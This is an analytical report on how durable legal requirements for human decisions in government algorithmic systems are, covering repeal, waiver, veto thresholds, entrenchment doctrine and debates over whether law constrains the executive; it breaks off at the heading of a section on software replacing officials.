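# How Durable Are Legal Requirements for Human Decisions? Repeal, Delay and Waiver by Executives and Legislatures

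## What human-decision requirements are and how they can be undone

A human-decision requirement is a legal rule that a person must make, approve, supervise or, on request, review a given decision. Governments began to write such rules as their agencies adopted software that scores people or makes decisions about them, such as whom to release before trial, which family a child-protection worker should visit, and who qualifies for a benefit. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes human-in-the-loop clauses as a significant new trend in US state bills in 2025 and 2026.

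Some of these rules bind private companies. In September 2026, California's governor signed a law requiring a human to corroborate a dismissal if the employer relied mainly on an automated system, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Rules that bind the government itself are harder to keep in place, because the body that must obey the rule can often change it or has a large say in changing it.

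### Three forms of the requirement

The strictest form of the rule requires a human to make the decision. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), for example, requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision on pre-trial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. An AI tool may still supply a recommendation or prediction, and the parties may challenge its use as the law allows.

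A looser form lets the software run but requires a human to supervise it. New York's LOADinG Act of 2024 barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance, or for anything with a material impact on a person's rights, safety or welfare, unless the system was under continuing "meaningful human review". The reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits and have the authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions.

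The third form gives the person affected a right to human review. A claimant rejected by a computer program can ask an official to review the file and perhaps reverse the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the best-known model, and Green counted twelve laws and bills of this kind that expressly include a right to human intervention. The burden falls on the claimant, who must know about the right and use it after the decision has caused harm.

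Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish such rules by what happens if the human does nothing. The human is a "gate" if no decision comes out without them, and a "switch" if the decision goes ahead unless someone steps in. For example, an official who must approve a computer's action before it happens is a gate, while one who has a limited time to veto it is a switch. Virginia's rule creates a gate. Review on request is a switch that only the affected person can call for. New York's wording could have covered either design. A government that wants to remove human judgment can neutralise a switch by leaving the reviewer's post empty, but doing the same with a gate stops the whole process.

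### Why human officials limit executive power

The usual argument for human review is that people catch errors. Another is that it limits leaders' power, because presidents and ministers act through subordinates, who do not always comply. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists the reasons for this in the US. The law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute those who break it, and officials have their own moral and political commitments. Some also disclose what they know, as insiders did with the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib.

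Officials also have quieter methods. Drawing on experience as a Justice Department lawyer, Rozenshtein (2025) describes civil servants who delay directives or misinterpret guidance. The lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the real limit on presidential power has always been practical, because no one person can follow what nearly three million employees are doing. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) similarly argues that executive orders often have no real effect until the civil service puts them into practice.

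Suppose a president orders an agency to cut off benefits in districts that voted for the other party. Among a few hundred caseworkers, some will refuse, some will ask for the order in writing, and somebody will probably call a journalist or resign. If software does the caseworkers' job, carrying out the order takes only a change of settings. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that government AI systems will by default be optimised for obedience and engineered to keep secrets. Designers could build some resistance back in. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a system could report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with court orders, but they pose these as research questions. Until someone answers them, a human-decision requirement is a direct way to keep someone involved who can refuse. That person can also answer for the decision afterwards. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that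 citizens and institutions can question a human official, whereas AI decision-making may be too complex for people to review without more AI. It treats this as one way a state could drift out of its citizens' control.

This argument has limits. Bureaucratic friction slows lawful policies as well as unlawful ones, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about how much of it is healthy. How much officials resist is also disputed. Yong (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, contrasts the view of the British civil service as a "constitutional backstop" under Boris Johnson with another that stresses how far officials support the ministers they serve. Requiring a human to decide also does not guarantee that the human will be independent, since an executive who controls appointments can appoint a loyalist.

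The worry is mostly about the next government. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models institutions that adopt AI-assisted procedures under pressure to modernise and then pass them to a successor, who may undermine them openly or covertly. In the United States, a successor would already inherit many uses of AI. The federal inventory listed 3,611 in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Many of these uses involve no decision about a person.

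### The four legal ranks

A rule's legal rank is its level in the hierarchy of law, which determines who may change the rule and by what procedure. A lower-ranked rule may not contradict a higher-ranked one, so a president cannot issue an order permitting what a valid statute forbids. The EU has roughly equivalent ranks.

| Rank | Who makes and changes it in the United States | Rough EU equivalent |
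|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states, by supermajorities; courts interpret it | The treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | A regulation or directive, which the Parliament and the Council normally adopt together |
| Agency regulation | A department or agency, within powers that a statute gives it, usually after public comment | Delegated and implementing acts of the Commission |
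| Executive directive | The president, the budget office or a department head | Commission guidance |

Some legal terms mean different things in the EU and the US. EU "regulations" and "directives" are both legislation and rank with American statutes. An EU directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, whereas a US president's directive instructs staff. The last row is the loosest match, since a US executive directive binds the government's own employees, while Commission guidance mostly explains the law to people outside the Commission.

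A requirement's form does not determine its legal rank. Virginia requires a human decision by statute, while Canada has a similar rule in an executive directive, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires a human to make the final decision wherever a federal decision is likely to have a high or very high impact. At the federal level, the United States has relied on the lowest rank. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026), in *United States*, report that no national act defines automated administrative decisions and that the working definitions of AI and automated systems are in executive policy directives.

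### Ways to undo a rule

Repeal is the formal act of ending a rule, usually called rescission when the rule is an executive directive. New York shows how quickly a legislature can repeal a rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act on 21 December 2024, with its core provisions due to take effect a year later. On 14 February 2025, she signed an amending act that removed the human-review rule (Byte Back, *New York LOADinG Act Amended*). The amending bill replaced the ban on unreviewed systems and the definition of meaningful review with a duty to publish a list of automated employment tools (New York State Senate, 2025). A law of December 2025 restored part of the review requirement and extended it to every government agency in the state, but another act repealed it again two months later.

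The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces this history and notes that the review rules never bound an agency. It also describes how this can happen in New York, where a governor may sign a bill on the private understanding that a later bill will revise it. Hochul has done so with roughly one bill in seven.

The same statute also banned using AI to displace public employees or take over their existing duties. That ban survived every revision, and lawmakers extended it from state agencies to school districts, counties and cities. Both sets of rules had the same legal rank, so rank cannot explain why only one lasted. Public-sector unions had lobbied for the job protections and helped draft their extension, which probably mattered. But the institute is a critic of those protections, and it concedes that the negotiations left too little record to show why the balance shifted. The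 job protections also have a sunset clause, which is a repeal scheduled in advance. Under the 2026 act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), they expire on 1 July 2028 unless lawmakers renew them.

A weakening amendment keeps the rule but narrows what it covers. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 opens important public tasks to full automation by relaxing the Article 22 restrictions except where a decision uses special category data, such as health records, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local-government technology office. A delay leaves the text unchanged but postpones the date from which it applies, as the EU has done with duties under its AI Act.

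A waiver is official permission to depart from a rule in a given case, or class of cases, while the rule stays in force. For example, the US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons lets the deputy secretary waive its senior-level review in cases of urgent military need. Emergencies can also speed up changes to the rule itself. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) cites one interviewee who works in defence surveillance in a country whose law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The interviewee said that humans stayed in direct control because of this law, and predicted that it would change rapidly in an active conflict.

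Non-enforcement means declining to apply a rule, or to punish breaches of it, without repealing it. US courts presume that they may not review an agency's choice not to enforce, a doctrine that Rozenshtein traces to *Heckler v. Chaney* and similar cases and to the scarcity of agency resources. Those cases concern enforcement against other people. An agency that skips a human review the law requires of it is breaking the rule itself, and the practical question is whether anyone can sue it.

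Finally, a higher level of government can override a lower one. Congress can displace state law within its constitutional powers, though it is less certain how far Congress could dictate a state's instructions to its own agencies. European Union law overrides conflicting national rules in its member states.

Repeal, amendment and delay produce a dated public document with a name on it, but a waiver may stay confidential and non-enforcement may leave no document. A list of the rules still in force will therefore overstate how many are still applied.

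### Durability and effectiveness

A rule can stay in force even if the human review it requires does little good, and the evidence on whether such review helps is discouraging. Green concluded that people are mostly bad at judging when an algorithm has gone wrong. Police in London believed a live facial recognition system was three times as accurate as it actually was. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), on policing, argues that the problem is built in, because agencies adopt general-purpose AI to save staff time and careful review uses up that time, so they save time only to the extent that review becomes less careful. Baum and Laux note that an official who clicks "approve" on every case satisfies a requirement for human approval without overseeing anything.

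Most of this research measures how well people catch errors. It is less informative about whether they would refuse an unlawful order, which takes a different skill. A caseworker who cannot tell a good risk score from a bad one may still recognise an instruction to punish political opponents, provided they read the files. The rest of this report is about durability. Effectiveness comes up again only because a government can more easily justify dropping a review that achieves little.

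### Three views

One view is that a rule lasts longer when more people must agree to change it, so an important requirement belongs in a statute or a constitution. A more sceptical view is that no written rule binds a determined executive, who can read it narrowly, waive it or ignore it whatever its legal rank. A third view is that durability is the wrong aim, because AI and the evidence about human review are changing fast, and a rule that is hard to revise may lock in a poor safeguard whose drawbacks grow over time.

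The first two views differ on two factual questions: whether executives who want to be free of such a rule bother to change it formally, and whether courts, legislators or officials stop them when they do not. The third view differs from the first on how much human judgment will still add as the software improves, and on whether it is worse to lose a good requirement too easily or to be stuck with a bad one.

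## The case for putting the requirement in statute or the constitution

An executive directive that requires human decisions binds everyone in the executive except the president, who can rescind it alone, without giving notice or reasons. People who want the requirement in a statute or a constitution want to prevent this by making its removal depend on the agreement of somebody outside the executive.

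Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement a change requires. George Tsebelis, who developed the idea in the 1990s, argued that a policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart. If one party controls both chambers and the presidency, and its members all want the rule gone, the three veto players act as one. New York's human-review rule was a statute, and it was removed in under two months once the governor and the legislature agreed to drop it.

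### Counting the votes

The US numbers show how far apart the ranks are. They assume that all 435 representatives and all 100 senators vote.

| Where the rule sits | Who must agree to remove it | Who can block its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Executive directive | The president | Nobody |
| Agency regulation | The agency, after public notice, comment and a reasoned explanation | A court, if somebody sues |
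| Statute, if the president wants repeal | 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president | 218 representatives or 41 senators |
| Statute, if the president opposes repeal | 290 representatives and 67 senators | The president, with 146 representatives or 34 senators |
| Constitution | 290 representatives, 67 senators and 38 states | 146 representatives, 34 senators or 13 states |

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but Senate rules require 60 votes to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can block one by keeping debate open (a filibuster). The president has no part in amending the Constitution. Article V, quoted in *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002), requires two-thirds of both chambers to propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states to ratify it. Two-thirds of the state legislatures can instead call for a convention to propose amendments,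 which bypasses Congress, but 38 states must still ratify them. The thirteen least populous states, which had less than 5% of the population in the 2020 census, could together block the repeal of a constitutional requirement.

A regulation falls in between. The agency that issued it can repeal it without the consent of anyone outside the executive. But the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how US agencies make rules, generally requires the agency to publish its plan, invite comments and give its reasons, and courts may set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

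The leading case on repeal is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977, the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts. A new secretary reopened the question in February 1981, and the department's safety agency delayed the rule by a year and then rescinded it. The agency reasoned that the rule might save few lives because carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in almost every car, and owners could permanently detach most of them. It had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court found the explanation inadequate. It held that courts should judge the removal of a rule by the same test as its adoption, so the agency must look at the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice.

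The Supreme Court later made clear that this test is not very demanding. *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009) concerned a broadcasting regulator that had begun to treat a single swear word on air as indecent, after years of letting isolated ones pass. The Court rejected a lower court's view that changing a policy requires a fuller justification than adopting a new one. An agency must show that it knows it is changing course and must have good reasons, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. Sometimes it must also address its own earlier findings of fact, or people's reliance on the old policy.

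Suppose a benefits agency had required caseworkers to review every refusal because it found that they catch many wrongful ones. To drop the rule, the agency would have to address that finding. It could probably do so with research like Green's on how badly people spot an algorithm's mistakes. A president who wants to repeal a regulation therefore faces delay and some risk in court, but an agency that follows the required procedure can usually repeal it.

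Even this protection may shrink. The administrative lawyer Richard Pierce warns in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that a Supreme Court committed to the literal text of statutes could overrule *State Farm*, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not spell out so strict a test. Pierce adds that no statute requires the president to give reasons at all. *State Farm* therefore does not protect a requirement that rests on an executive order.

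### The veto before and after enactment

A president needs far less support in Congress to block a bill than to repeal a law. Suppose Congress passes a bill requiring an official to decide disability claims, but the president wants software to decide them. The president can veto the bill, and needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto. If an earlier president had already signed the bill into law, the new president would need 218 representatives and 60 senators to repeal it.

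The best argument for a statute is that, once it is enacted, the president it restrains cannot remove it alone. The rule does have to pass while the sitting president accepts it, or as part of a bill that the president cannot realistically veto. A later president who supports the rule can protect it by vetoing a repeal, which Congress could then enact only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

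The 60-vote threshold is the least secure number in the calculation because it comes from the Senate's own rules, not the Constitution. Until the 1970s, ending a filibuster took two-thirds of senators (Michigan Public, 2026). A simple majority of 51 could abolish the threshold by overriding the normal procedure for changing the rules (The Washington Times, 2025). President Trump was pressing for this in March 2026, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, told him that the votes were not there (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Builds Pressure to End Filibuster But K Street Has Doubts*, 2026). Without the filibuster, any party that held the presidency and both chambers could repeal a human-decision statute by itself.

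A waiver clause can undo most of the protection gained by putting the requirement in statute. If the law lets the president suspend human review in an emergency, one signature is again enough to lift it. Congress used to have an easy way to keep control of such powers, the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers cancel particular uses of a power Congress had granted. Justice Lewis Powell of the Supreme Court observed in 1983 that Congress had put such vetoes into hundreds of statutes since the 1930s.

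The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the case in which Powell wrote. An immigration statute let the attorney general suspend a deportation, and let either chamber of Congress overrule the suspension. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, won a suspension in 1974. A year and a half later, the House cancelled it without debate or a recorded vote, by a resolution that members had not seen in print. The Court held that this was lawmaking, which required a vote of both chambers and presentation to the president, who could veto it. Congress is therefore bound by its delegation of power until it changes or revokes that delegation by law.

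Under the practice that *Chadha* ended, 218 representatives could have cancelled a president's decision to suspend human review. Now Congress has to pass a bill, which the president who issued the waiver will presumably veto, and then override the veto with two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Amar (2026) argues more generally in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine* that delegated power is most objectionable when it is hard to reclaim, and that a president can veto any attempt to reclaim it.

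In the tariff case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, Justice Neil Gorsuch gave this "retrieval problem" as a reason for courts to hesitate before reading a statute as a broad grant of power. An opinion piece, *Congress has more power than it thinks*, replies that Congress has other tools for resisting a president who threatens a veto, including careful drafting. If a waiver lapses after 90 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it, the president is the one who must find 218 representatives and 60 senators to keep it in force.

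### The European thresholds

No European Union official can repeal a regulation or directive alone. Under the EU treaties, the Commission normally has to propose the change. The Parliament must then approve it by a majority of the votes cast, which is 361 if all 720 members vote. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must also approve it by a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population between them can block it. Changing the treaties themselves requires every member state to agree to the change and ratify it, so any one of the 27 can block it.

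The EU arrangement differs from the American one in two ways. First, Congress can take up a repeal without the president's agreement, whereas the Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal but normally cannot repeal or pass a law without one. Second, Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits fully automated decisions, applies mostly to companies and national authorities, and the ministers who run those authorities also vote in the Council. A single government cannot release itself from the rule, but a large enough group of governments can if the Commission and the Parliament agree. The delay to the AI Act's duties shows that these bodies do sometimes agree.

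### Why governments bind themselves

The philosopher Jon Elster compared a government that makes its own decisions hard to undo to Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had grown more sceptical and argued that people who write constitutions are often binding others. That is probably the more realistic picture of a human-decision requirement, which a legislature uses to bind the executive, or today's majority uses to bind a successor it distrusts.

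A government can still benefit from binding itself. Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), studied English public finance around the revolution of 1688. Before the revolution, kings could change the terms of their loans, and lenders were wary. Afterwards the Crown needed Parliament's consent, its promises to repay became more believable, and the government could borrow far more at lower rates. Posner and Vermeule apply the same reasoning to modern debt and to military base closures. Members of Congress may all agree that some bases should close, but each expects to give in to local pressure, so they do better to hand the choice to an independent commission in advance. Legislators might likewise protect human review now because they expect to be tempted to cut it in the next budget crisis.

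The debt example applies only partly. A lender notices a missed payment and can refuse to lend again, but a claimant wrongly turned down by a program may not know that a human should have looked at the file, and has little to withhold from the government in return.

Under traditional US legal doctrine, a legislature cannot bind later ones. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court let Ohio move a county seat that an earlier statute had "permanently established" in the town of Canfield, because each legislature has as much power to repeal a law as its predecessor had to enact it. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes this as the consensus view. On that view, Congress could require a human decision on every benefits claim, but it could not provide that only a two-thirds vote may repeal the requirement.

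Posner and Vermeule think the doctrine is wrong. They first ask whether such a lock is possible. Suppose clause P requires the human decision and clause R requires a two-thirds vote to repeal P. A later simple majority could repeal R and then P. The solution is for R to require a two-thirds vote for its own repeal too, so that a simple majority can repeal neither clause.

Posner and Vermeule mainly argue that nothing in the Constitution forbids a legislature from setting voting rules that bind later ones, and that legislatures already do similar things by other means. Congress may write a statute that expires on a set date, so a later Congress that wants to keep the law must pass it again. A legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park for good may replace the smooth paths with gravel, and a later majority that wants the cyclists back must then pay for new paving. Posner and Vermeule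 see no principled difference between changing the next legislature's physical surroundings and changing its voting rules.

Critics, whose arguments Levinson and Sachs collect, reply that later legislatures know more than earlier ones, that a brief majority with extreme views could do lasting damage, and that majority rule has to mean rule by the present majority. The gravel argument seems to me a fair criticism of the doctrine's logic, but the courts have not adopted it.

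Congress currently has no form of law between an ordinary statute and a constitutional amendment. The two chambers could make repeal harder through their own rules. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) lists options such as limiting when members may introduce a repeal bill, requiring hearings, or requiring a supermajority at some stage. But a chamber can also change its rules, as the argument over the filibuster shows.

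### Entrenchment by political means

Levinson and Sachs argue that lawyers worry too much about formal barriers to repeal, because politicians can make a policy last without them. Their main example is Social Security, the US public pension, which Congress could repeal like any other statute. Older Americans were not a powerful group before the programme existed, but it gave them benefits to defend and the means to organise, and they became a formidable lobby against cuts. Franklin Roosevelt intended something like this. Politicians can also change who belongs to the electorate, or move a decision to a body that their opponents do not control, such as a court or an independent agency.

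This account fits what happened in New York better than an explanation based on legal rank. Unions backed the job protections that survived there, while human review would have benefited scattered claimants, most of whom would never have heard of it. One case cannot prove the theory, and Levinson and Sachs warn that a law may last because it stays popular, which is not entrenchment. Still, a drafter who wants human review to last might do well to give an organised group, such as caseworkers, a stake in it.

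A short suspension of a rule requiring human decisions could have permanent effects, even if the rule is never repealed. Once an agency has dismissed its caseworkers and rebuilt its procedures around software, bringing human decisions back means hiring and training people, and the software supplier has a reason to resist losing its contract.

Legal rank still matters, but it looks less sufficient on its own. Levinson and Sachs adopt the view in Levinson's *Parchment and Politics* (2011) that formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient for political stability. Even the US Constitution has changed mainly through reinterpretation rather than amendment. Thirteen states can block an amendment, but they cannot stop the Supreme Court from reading an existing clause differently.

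### The same thresholds block enactment and correction

One objection is that a rule usually takes as many votes to make as to remove. A human-decision bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate may never pass, whereas a president could issue a directive tomorrow. Pierce thinks Congress has lost the ability to compromise over the past quarter-century. In an article quoted by Newsday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the filibuster a "standing veto for the minority" that now blocks even routine government.

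This objection is weaker than it looks as an argument against seeking a statute. A president can issue the directive now and ask Congress to codify it later. A statute also has to pass only once, and if it has no expiry date, it stays in force even under later Congresses that could not have passed it. The objection does show that a statute is a poor emergency measure, and that the version Congress passes may be weaker than the directive it replaces.

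The harder problem is correcting a requirement that turns out to be a mistake. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) describes the trade-off that insulating law from change makes it more predictable but frustrates democratic majorities. Suppose a statute requires an official to read every file, and later research finds that the officials introduce more mistakes than they remove. The agency must keep following the rule, and 41 senators can block its repeal. In a passage that Lawfare quotes from the tariff case, Gorsuch defends slow and deliberative lawmaking as the purpose of the system. That is a reasonable answer to a president who wants to act quickly, but it offers little to claimants harmed by a mistaken rule.

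The objection largely succeeds against a constitutional amendment, because fixing the wording of a review procedure should not require the approval of 38 states. It has less force against a statute, which a president and a modest cross-party majority can correct, and they are more likely to agree when the harm is plain. Legislators can also divide the rule between a statute and a regulation. The statute would require that an official with the power to reverse the software decide each case, and the regulation would set out how much of the file the official must read, what training is necessary and which trivial decisions are exempt. The agency could then revise these details as the evidence changed. The drawback is that the executive would control them, and a regulation that allowed thirty seconds per file could leave little of the human decision the statute requires.

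## The case that written rules do not bind a determined executive

The number of votes needed to repeal a rule matters only if an executive who lacks those votes still obeys the rule. A president who wants software to decide disability claims, but cannot find 60 senators to repeal the statute that forbids it, might use the software anyway. Sceptics about written rules think the statute would do little to prevent this.

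### Madison's parchment barriers

In *The Federalist 48* (1788), James Madison doubted that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers," would keep each branch of government within its constitutional bounds. He drew his evidence from the American states. Pennsylvania's constitution required the legislature to print public bills so that people could consider them before they passed. A council that examined the record in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had passed a great number of laws without doing so, for no apparent reason. The legislature had also violated the right to jury trial and changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed.

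Madison was mostly worried about legislatures, though people now quote the phrase against presidents. Madison thought an executive had narrower and simpler powers, so any attempt to exceed them would be obvious and would fail. The Pennsylvania council had found frequent breaches by the executive too, but Madison attributed most of them to the war or the legislature's wishes. Madison added that Pennsylvania's executive was a committee, whose members felt little individual responsibility.

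Madison's argument also applies to presidents, because he thought the barriers failed when officials depended on the branch they were supposed to check. The essay quotes Thomas Jefferson on Virginia, whose constitution separated the three branches but left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Jefferson concluded that they were unlikely to resist if the legislature took over their powers. A caseworker whose job depends on the president's appointees is in much the same position.

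Levinson traces the doubt back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that a ruler who can make and repeal laws is not bound by them, because he can release himself whenever he likes. Hobbes's argument does not apply directly to an American president, who cannot repeal a statute. To extend it to presidents, a sceptic has to show that the president controls what the statute means in practice.

### How the rule comes back to the executive

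Suppose the statute requires an official to decide every disability claim. The sceptic's argument then runs as follows:

1. The president's appointees run the benefits agency. They choose the officials who are supposed to decide the claims, set their workload, and can move or dismiss many of them.
2. The officials start approving whatever the software recommends, and somebody asks whether this still counts as a human decision. Lawyers inside the executive answer the question. The most influential work in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive treats as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules them.
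3. If the agency breaks the statute outright and the breach is a crime, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.
4. A court may order the agency to obey, but the agency's own staff have to carry out the order.

At almost every step, the executive itself applies the rules meant to restrain it. Bradley and Morrison (2013) give an example in *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*. After the Office of Legal Counsel wrote memos defending harsh interrogation of suspected terrorists, the Justice Department's own ethics office found that the lawyers had committed professional misconduct. The department reviewed the finding and agreed with many of the criticisms of the memos, but rejected the misconduct charge.

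Courts are the obvious exception, since judges do not work for the president. Levinson replies that this leaves unexplained why people who command money and guns obey judges, who have neither. Bradley and Morrison could still write in 2013 that modern presidents did not seem to seriously consider disregarding Supreme Court decisions, and suggested that the political damage might be the reason. Such compliance helps a claimant who wins a judgment, but many breaches of a human-decision requirement will never reach a court.

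A weakness of the argument is that it treats the executive as one person. The officials in the first step and the lawyers in the second are different people from the president, and some will refuse. The sceptics and their critics disagree mostly about how often this happens and how much it matters.

### *The Executive Unbound*

*The Executive Unbound*, by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, published around the end of 2010, is the fullest modern statement of the sceptical view. A review in Law & Liberty quotes their claim that the legally constrained executive is "a historical curiosity". According to a critical review by Huq (2012), *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, they argue that Congress and the courts know less than the executive and move more slowly. Congress typically fails to foresee a crisis and then grants broad powers once it arrives, while judges act later still and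 worry about their own legitimacy. General statutes such as the Administrative Procedure Act have so many exceptions and flexible standards that they do little to constrain the executive. One of their examples is the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, where court orders accounted for less than 4% of releases.

In *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, Posner says the book argued that the executive makes most policy, largely because Congress has delegated the power to do so, and that Congress can formally take this power back. He complained that readers had exaggerated this into a claim that presidents have unlimited power. But he also predicted that, if Donald Trump's presidency went badly, Congress would pass new statutes to restrain presidents and these would erode as quickly as the ones it passed after Richard Nixon resigned. A statute requiring human decisions that Congress passed after a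 scandal over government software would be a law of this kind.

In *The Executive Unbound, revisited*, Posner and Vermeule support this view with twelve events that took place under President Obama after their book appeared. The administration used waivers under an education law to push states into adopting new standards, and waivers under a welfare law to weaken its work requirements. It delayed rules under the Affordable Care Act despite clear statutory deadlines, and agencies missed dozens of deadlines under the Dodd-Frank financial reform act.

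The list is better evidence that presidents stretch statutes than that they defy them. Even an aggressive waiver uses a power that Congress granted. In one of the twelve cases, a dispute over recognising foreign governments, the president disobeyed a statute, but the Supreme Court held that the recognition power belonged to the president alone. The delayed health-care rules and missed deadlines come closest to plain breaches. They are also the most relevant to human review, because an agency can fail to set up a review process just as it can fail to write a rule.

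A list of breaches also omits the times when the executive held back or was stopped, and Huq gives several examples. In 2011, Obama declined to borrow beyond the legal debt ceiling without Congress, even though Posner and Vermeule had urged him to in the *New York Times*. In the 2008 financial crisis, when their theory suggests the executive would act more or less alone, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson got down on one knee before the Speaker of the House to plead for legislation. Congress also stopped Obama from emptying Guantánamo by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on moving detainees.

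The Guantánamo example suggests that Congress could reinforce a human-decision requirement by forbidding an agency to spend money on software that decides claims without an official. The agency may be able to argue that an official's quick glance counts as a human decision, but it would find it harder to justify a payment that Congress had expressly banned.

### Why presidents comply when no court makes them

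Pildes (2012) argues in *How Much Does Law Constrain the President?* that the evidence for an unbound presidency is thin and that its proponents rarely address contrary evidence. Pildes adds that even a president who cared only about costs and benefits would have strong reasons to obey the law far more often than Posner and Vermeule imply. One reason is that thousands of officials rely on legal rules to know who is responsible for what.

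Bradley and Morrison explain the other reasons in more detail. Government lawyers are all trained to take law seriously, and career lawyers keep their habits from one administration to the next. They care about their reputations after they leave office. Opponents in Congress can do more damage to a policy that looks illegal. A president who defends a decision in legal terms also faces some pressure to follow the same principle later. Chafetz, replying to Levinson, adds that some people feel a moral obligation to obey the law.

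Their best example comes from the presidency of George W. Bush. The White House wanted the Justice Department to certify that a secret programme of warrantless surveillance was lawful. The attorney general, the deputy attorney general and the head of the Office of Legal Counsel refused unless the White House changed the programme. When the White House threatened to go ahead anyway, they and the director of the FBI prepared to resign, and the White House gave in. By one account, Bush told the acting attorney general, James Comey, that the president decides what the law is for the executive branch. Comey agreed, but said it was up to him what the Justice Department could certify.

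Bush won the argument about who interprets the law but still had to change the programme, because people whose cooperation the sceptic's argument assumes refused to give it. The episode is therefore good evidence against the claim that law never restrains a determined president, but weaker evidence that law reliably does. In 2011, Obama continued military operations in Libya past the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution. Posner and Vermeule note that the administration ignored the contrary views of the Office of Legal Counsel. In public, it relied on the State Department's legal adviser, who testified that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". A president who can choose between lawyers needs only one to agree. Bradley and Morrison themselves do not claim that the restraint is sufficient.

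This reply is strongest for a human-decision requirement when the stakes are high enough for senior people to risk their jobs. A secret surveillance programme was important enough, and an order to let software choose military targets might be. A gradual weakening of human review in a benefits office probably would not be. An agency lawyer would be asked whether, say, thirty seconds with a file counts as "review". Such lawyers are usually expected to find a respectable defence for a policy that others have already chosen, and on a question like this they can find one.

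### Written limits as signals

A different reply starts from the danger of resisting alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials have an interest in respecting limits on their power when they expect enough people to react together to a breach. A written limit helps because everyone can see the same line and expect others to react when an official crosses it. Madison similarly wrote, in a letter to Jefferson that Levinson quotes, that a bill of rights could serve as a signal for "rousing & uniting" the community against its rulers.

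A small example with invented numbers shows how this works for officials. Two officials receive an order to cut off benefits in districts that voted for the other party, and the order fails only if both refuse. If both refuse, the president backs down and each official gains 5, the value they place on stopping the order. If only one refuses, the president's appointees dismiss that official, who loses 10. An official who complies gets 0.

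If *p* is the probability that the other official will refuse, then refusing is worth 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 0 only when *p* is above two-thirds. Both officials may detest the order and still carry it out if each thinks there is only an even chance that the other will refuse. A clear legal rule can raise *p* above two-thirds without changing anybody's values, because each official knows that the other has read the rule, and that the other knows the same about them.

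This explains how a rule can have an effect without a court to enforce it, which the circularity argument seems to rule out. But it can do so only if people can recognise a breach, which is often hard with human-decision requirements. Staff and journalists can see when someone breaks the rule "an official must sign every refusal", but they will argue about what breaches a requirement for "meaningful human review".

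Written rules also hold only if enough people care about them. Weingast notes that differences among citizens make coordination hard, and a ruler can exploit those differences by harming one group while leaving the rest alone. Madison expected written rights to work when officials acted against the majority and to fail when the majority was the threat, because a minority then had no stronger force to call on. Disability claimants are usually a minority, and they are often not popular.

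### When software replaces the officials

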